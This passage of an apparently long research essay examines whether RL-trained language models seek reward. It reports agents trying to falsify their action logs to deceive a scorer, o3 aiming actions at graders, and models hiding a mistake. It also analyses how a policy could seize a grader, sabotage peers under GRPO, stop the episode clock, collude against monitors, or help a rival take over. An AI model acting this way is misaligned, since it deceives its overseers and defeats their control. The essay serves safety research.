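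The agents could not see the scorer, but they inferred from the benchmark's published description that it would check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would catch them using it. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions to deceive the scorer. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, but OpenAI had not installed it, and the answers would have passed.

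This is remarkable evidence that a policy can act on a guess about a grader, but weaker evidence about what the agents wanted. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could get only the score and never had to choose between that and doing the task. METR's investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

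Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that helped the others. An agent that pursued only its own score would normally refuse. But some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that it no longer had a score to lose. According to METR, agents also joined the attack because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The group worked towards a passing score, but its members could have cooperated from a mixture of motives.

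### What would count as reward-seeking

Turner classifies nearly all the reward hacking seen so far as specification gaming, which he considers irrelevant to his prediction about reward optimizers. A reward optimizer might instead search for whatever input gets the highest score from its reward model.

The distinction also applies to what models write. If a model reasons that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees four possible explanations:

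- It is using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It has learned from its training text that AI systems talk about reward, and is following the pattern.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It wants reward for its own sake.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment is evidence against loose use of the word as a full explanation, at least for the late o3 checkpoint. If the model meant only doing well by its users or developers, it should not have followed the grader when the documents said that their wishes conflicted with the grader's. The model was also probably not just repeating a pattern from pretraining, since the early and late checkpoints were pretrained on the same text, yet the behavior increased over training. But training could have strengthened the role of a reward-seeking AI that the model had first learned from that text. The measure does not distinguish wanting reward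 as a means from wanting it for its own sake.

A model can also aim an action at the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. When the reasoning does mention a grader, the grader may still not be the reason for the action. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a test in which a user claims to be one of the model's graders, and records separately whether the reasoning mentions the claim, gives it as a reason to comply, or suspects a trick.

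Turner has set criteria for a result that would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show a model trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the completed task over the completed task without more reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
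3. The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

None of the results described here, including those from 2026, meets all three.

| Result | Chooses reward over the task | Comes from standard training | Acts on the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Not tested as a choice | No, the loopholes were deliberate | In 45 of 32,768 trials |
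| Self-graded training | Not tested as a choice | No, the model controlled its reward by design | Yes, by raising its grade |
| Late o3 with new beliefs about its grader | Not tested, since breaking the promise finished the task | Yes, apart from the added beliefs | No |
| Late o3 in the toy environment | Often, but in one simple task | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face incident | Not tested, since many tasks were impossible | Unknown | Yes, agents tried to deceive the scorer |

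The 87% in the promise experiment is above Turner's threshold but measures something else. The model gave up honesty and got both the finished task and the reward it expected in return. In the coding-style tests, the task got done whichever quotation marks the model used, so pleasing the grader required little sacrifice.

The third condition is the most debatable. By Turner's definition, a model that chose actions purely because it expected a high score would be a reward optimizer, even if it never tampered with the scoring system. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that experiments had not tested for this kind of reward optimizer, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell why a model had acted. Højmark and colleagues have since developed part of such a test. A result could therefore refute his general claim without refuting his forecast.

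He made a second, stricter forecast about the cause. A result counts against it only if it meets all three conditions and at least one further requirement. The result must hold in a model that has read nothing about AI, hold after researchers have reliably removed the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or come with a credible analysis showing that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour.

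### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test could combine the belief changes with the choice that Turner describes. Researchers would take a checkpoint from an ordinary training run in which reward never entered the policy's input. They would place copies in a sealed environment with many different tasks and a results file that the model can edit. In each task, the model could either finish the work or write a full score into the file, but not both, and the two would take equal effort.

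The copies would differ only in what they had learned from documents. The first would believe that the file determines its reward. The second would believe that nobody reads the file and that finished work determines its reward. The third would believe that the file determines its reward, but that this is its last episode, after which nobody will train or use it again.

| What drives the model | File determines reward | Finished work determines reward | File determines reward, last episode |
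|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Works | Works | Works |
| A habit of editing results files | Edits | Edits | Edits |
| Reward for its own sake | Edits | Works | Edits |
| A later goal that reward protects | Edits | Works | Has no reason to edit |

The second copy tests whether the behaviour is a habit or the pursuit of reward, and the third tests whether the model pursues reward as a means or as an end. With 300 trials per condition, about the number in the promise experiment, the margin of error would be roughly five percentage points at a true rate of 70%. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether reinforcement learning had produced the behaviour. A model following a stereotype about AI would produce the results listed for a model that seeks reward for its own sake, so the researchers would also need to test a model whose pretraining left out text containing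 that stereotype.

The proposed experiment would work only if the model adopted the beliefs and treated the choice as real. When Højmark and colleagues stated the parties' preferences in the prompt instead of training the model on documents, GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that reasoned this way in the proposed experiment could finish every task and appear to care only about the work. Training on documents makes the setup harder to recognize, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long this will work, because a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief.

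## What there is to seize when no reward reaches the policy

Suppose training has produced an office robot that pursues the score in the basement log. The reward-seizure argument predicts that the robot will try to take control of its reward. But its input contains no reward that it could forge, so what it would seize depends on exactly what training taught it to pursue.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, divides the reward process into collecting information about what the system did, evaluating it, storing the score and using the score to change the weights. During training, success at one part nearly always comes with success at the others, so it is hard to tell from the scores which part a policy has learned to pursue. Carlsmith expects the differences to show later, when one policy might manipulate sensor readings,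 another the evaluators, and a third the numbers in a database.

### Four possible targets

| Target | Can the policy learn that it has succeeded? | Do more resources improve its control? | Does the target exist after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored number | Only if it can read the file in time | Yes, until the training algorithm has used the number | No, unless somebody keeps scoring |
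| The grader's approval | Sometimes, if the grader is a person it can see | Yes, if a real grader is at work | Only if somebody still runs the grader |
| The weight update | Almost never | They can secure an update, but its size has a limit | No |
| A visible stand-in, such as passing tests or praise | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, wherever there are tests or users |

A coding model with access to the results file could write a 1 in it and read the 1 back, but the grader may run after the model has finished and overwrite the file. To secure its score, the model would then have to change the grader's code, and it would probably never see whether the change worked. It would have to rely on its own beliefs about the training system, much as MuZero relies on predicted rewards. Those beliefs may be badly wrong, as when the Hugging Face agents believed in a check that did not exist.

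If the grader is a person, the policy may be able to see her reach for the button, and it can flatter or threaten her. If the grader is a reward model, the policy could get hold of a copy and search for answers that the copy scores highly. Carlsmith also distinguishes a real grader from a hypothetical one. A policy trained in 2023 might learn to do whatever the 2023 grader would have scored highly, and still do so in 2024, when nobody runs that grader any more. Such a policy would exploit the old grader's mistakes, but it couldn't raise its score by capturing a server, because that wouldn't change what the old grader would have said. Carlsmith thinks this goal is less likely than one that follows the current grader, since further training in 2024 would push the policy away from the old standard. He also doesn't rule out a policy seeking power on behalf of a hypothetical grader.

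The weight update can come apart from the stored number. Redwood Research describes a policy that seeks the reward actually used for the update. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that value, it would use the bug even if its tests failed and the log showed a low score. Under GRPO, this policy would face an odd limit. When one answer in a group of $G$ scores 1 and all the others score 0, the successful answer's advantage is

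$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{(1/G)(1 - 1/G)}} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of 64, the largest advantage an answer can have is about 7.94, even if the policy forges a score of a million. Giving every answer full marks would reinforce none of them, so the policy would do better to raise one answer's score and keep the others low. Redwood Research notes that GRPO would reinforce an attempt that successfully sabotaged the other attempts in its group. The policy would never find out that it had succeeded, because the update comes only after the episode.

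A policy that tampers with a visible stand-in for reward can see the result. A coding model can change a test and then see the message "all tests passed", or a chat assistant can steer a user into typing "perfect". Cohen's experiment with the paper and the camera applies to these signals because the policy observes them. But a policy that pursues the stored number gains nothing by forging them, and if the grader also runs hidden tests, forging the visible results deprives the policy of useful evidence about its score.

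### How long the episode lasts

The ten-step planner received a reward at every step, and protected tampering beat honest work only over horizons longer than eight steps. A language model usually gets a single score at the end. Let $h$ be the average score it expects from honest work and $s$ its chance of seizing the grader before scoring. If a successful seizure earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, seizure is the better plan when

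$$s > h$$

Suppose that seizing the grader takes five steps, and that the operators have a 10% chance of catching the model at each step. Then $s$ is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A model that expects a score of 0.9 from honest work will do the work, while a model that expects only 0.3 because its task is hard will try to seize the grader. If only four steps remain, neither can finish the seizure, so both do the work. A longer episode gives the model more time to try, but it does not multiply the prize as it did for the planner.

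Developers can also change $h$. Redwood Research suggests giving such a policy most of the reward it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. If the policy reliably scored 1 for honest work, it could not score higher by seizing the grader. Redwood Research calls the idea speculative and warns that it might make the system less useful.

Horizon matters even more after a successful seizure. Cohen's agent had a million years of reward to protect, so even a tiny gain in security was worth having. A policy that gets one score between 0 and 1 gains only 0.0000009 of a point by raising its chance of keeping control from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. Once the training algorithm has used that score, further protection gains it nothing. Before then, a strict maximizer would still accept a tiny improvement that required no sacrifice. Redwood Research argues that a capable enough system might find it more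 reliable to take its reward by force than to trust people to provide it, but shares some of the scepticism about whether such a modest goal would directly motivate taking over the whole world.

How long an episode lasts is not always obvious. Carlsmith defines an episode, roughly, as the period over which training penalizes a policy for ignoring the consequences of its actions. That period may differ from what the developers call an episode. He cites work by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents, trained to maximize only immediate reward, came to optimize across episodes. Redwood Research counts all the actions that share a reward as one episode. A model that earns separate rewards for doing a task and for checking its own work therefore has two episodes in one transcript, while a project spread over many transcripts with a single score is one episode. If a policy treats its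 whole deployment as one episode, it may have months to carry out a seizure.

AIXI's formula gives it a long horizon, but training on episode scores does not give a model one in the same way. Carlsmith thinks people often assume too quickly that a model that seeks the reward that training pushes it towards will also seek to maximize reward over all time.

A short episode is also less safe if the policy can prolong it, as Cohen warned on Hear This Idea with his example of an agent that breaks the clock. If capturing the grader takes 40 steps and an episode has ten, an agent that can disable the timer in three steps could keep the episode running long enough to capture the grader.

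This danger depends on what the policy has learned to count as the end of the episode. A policy that pursues reward within sixty minutes of real time gains nothing by breaking a clock. If it instead pursues all reward before the timer's signal, it has a reason to keep the timer stopped as long as reward keeps arriving, and it behaves more like AIXI. A language model that gets a single score at the end of an episode would get none if the episode never ended, so it would gain by delaying the end until it had taken control of the grader and then letting the episode finish.

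Policies with short episodes might also cooperate, though by default they have little reason to. If developers rewarded one reward-seeking copy for monitoring another, it would readily report the other. But, as with Cohen's artificial guards, one copy could promise the others high scores once it controlled the grader. This resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, a philosophical puzzle in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver on reaching town, but will have no selfish reason to pay once there. Redwood Research raises this puzzle for policies that care only about the return on a single action. Redwood finds it only slightly reassuring, because the copy in control would give up almost nothing by keeping its promise, so even a slight regard for its helpers would be enough.

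### An assistant without a grader

Suppose a law firm uses an AI assistant whose weights no longer change, and no program scores its conversations. The assistant notices that it misread a clause in a contract it summarized. In training, admitting such a mistake lowered its score by 0.2 on average. Besides seeking reward, it has a weaker aim of helping the client, which favours admitting the mistake and is worth 0.05 on the same scale. It will therefore admit the mistake if it believes the conversation is unscored, and stay quiet if it believes the conversation is scored as in training.

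If it is certain that nobody will ever score the conversation, only the weaker aim counts, so it admits the mistake. A policy with a harmful secondary aim would act on that instead. A policy that seeks only reward might carry on as though it were in training, but Redwood Research warns that it might instead reflect on what to pursue and settle on something quite different. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by the researchers who changed o3's beliefs about its grader, raises a similar problem. A model might learn that "the grader wants alignment and I want to please the grader", and this might not carry over to a setting without a clear grader.

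A policy that knows there is no score could also try to obtain one. Carlsmith distinguishes policies that care about the reward they will actually get from policies that care about the reward they would get if somebody selected the episode for evaluation. Only the first kind has a reason to get its conversation into the training data, perhaps by writing something that triggers a review. Carlsmith thinks this kind may be less likely, since training would penalize a policy that gave up reward to raise the chance of its episode being selected.

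The assistant may instead be unsure whether it is in training. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to being in training. If it weights its pursuit of reward by $q$, hiding the mistake is worth $0.2q$ and admitting it is worth 0.05, so it hides the mistake only if $q$ is above 25%. But some policies might act as though they were in training however strong the evidence against it, and such a policy would hide the mistake even if $q$ were one in a million. Redwood Research sees some reason to expect policies like this, because they keep pursuing reward in training even when they wrongly believe they have left it. Training may favor them only weakly, though, if it never makes a policy as confident of being deployed as real deployment does.

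Neither type has a live grader to seize at the law firm. A policy that acts as if it were in training may look for one, as o3 did in its working environment, and may tamper with whatever it mistakes for one. In the contract example, the more likely harm is a hidden mistake.

### Scores from the future

The assistant could also believe that someone will score the conversation later. Alex Mallen, who wrote Redwood Research's analyses of reward-seeking, argues that this belief could turn it against its developers even if no enemy contacts it. He thinks whoever ends up in power will probably use at least a few resources to reward AI systems for having helped, because doing so takes very little. They could go back to stored conversations and reinforce the helpful ones. They could also run many simulations of the assistant's situation in which helping them earns reward, so the assistant has to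 consider that it may be in one. A policy that responds to such distant incentives will try to please whoever it expects to give the rewards.

The party most likely to win control need not have the most influence over the assistant. Suppose the assistant gives its developers a 90% chance of staying in control and a rival a 10% chance of replacing them. It thinks the developers would have a 5% chance of ever going back to reward this conversation if they stayed in control, while a victorious rival would have a 60% chance. The chance of reward is then $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$ from the developers and $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ from the rival, so the assistant helps the rival. An extra 2% chance that the developers are scoring the conversation today would reverse the choice.

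Mallen calls the idea plausible but quite uncertain. One good reason to doubt it is that training has only ever rewarded policies for fairly immediate consequences, so a policy may not act to obtain a score that arrives years later. Another is that a policy that pursues the verdict of its original grader would ignore a new one. Redwood Research suggests that developers could delete the transcripts of AI monitors so that nobody could use them for training later, although this would not rule out rewards in simulations. Mallen also proposes training copies of a system in identical-looking situations with reward functions written by different people, and deploying only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. The aim is a policy that responds only to the developers' incentives.

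If the argument holds, it changes what a policy has reason to seize. The assistant at the law firm can't forge a score that doesn't exist yet, but it can help decide who will control the scoring. Redwood Research therefore classes systems that help with a takeover for this reason as schemers, even though they want reward.

### The premises that return

A reward-seeking policy chooses actions because it expects them to score well, so it fits the reward-seizure argument's definition of the agent even if it observes no reward. Of Cohen's six assumptions, it can also satisfy those about forming hypotheses and planning under uncertainty by using what it has read about graders and training. The assumptions that seizure is possible and that a stronger agent would win the contest apply to it as they do to any capable agent.

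The other two assumptions explain how an agent comes to adopt the proximal model. A policy that targets the stored number, an unseen grader's approval or the weight update usually cannot run the experiment they describe. It doesn't need to, because training has already given it the goal that Cohen's agent reaches by testing. But Cohen's argument is meant to cover almost any advanced planner that learns its goal from observations, whereas a goal given by training depends on what a particular training run happened to produce. Only the visible stand-in makes the experiment possible again, because the policy observes it.

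If reward is used only in training, there may also be nothing left to seize once training ends, and the policy may not plan far enough ahead for protecting reward indefinitely to be worthwhile. A policy might plan that far ahead if it treats its whole deployment as one episode or expects to be scored later. It might also want reward as a means to some distant goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers it more likely that current models seek to please their graders for its own sake. To test this, it proposes changing how much power a model believes its graders have over its long-term goals, then measuring whether the model works harder to please them.
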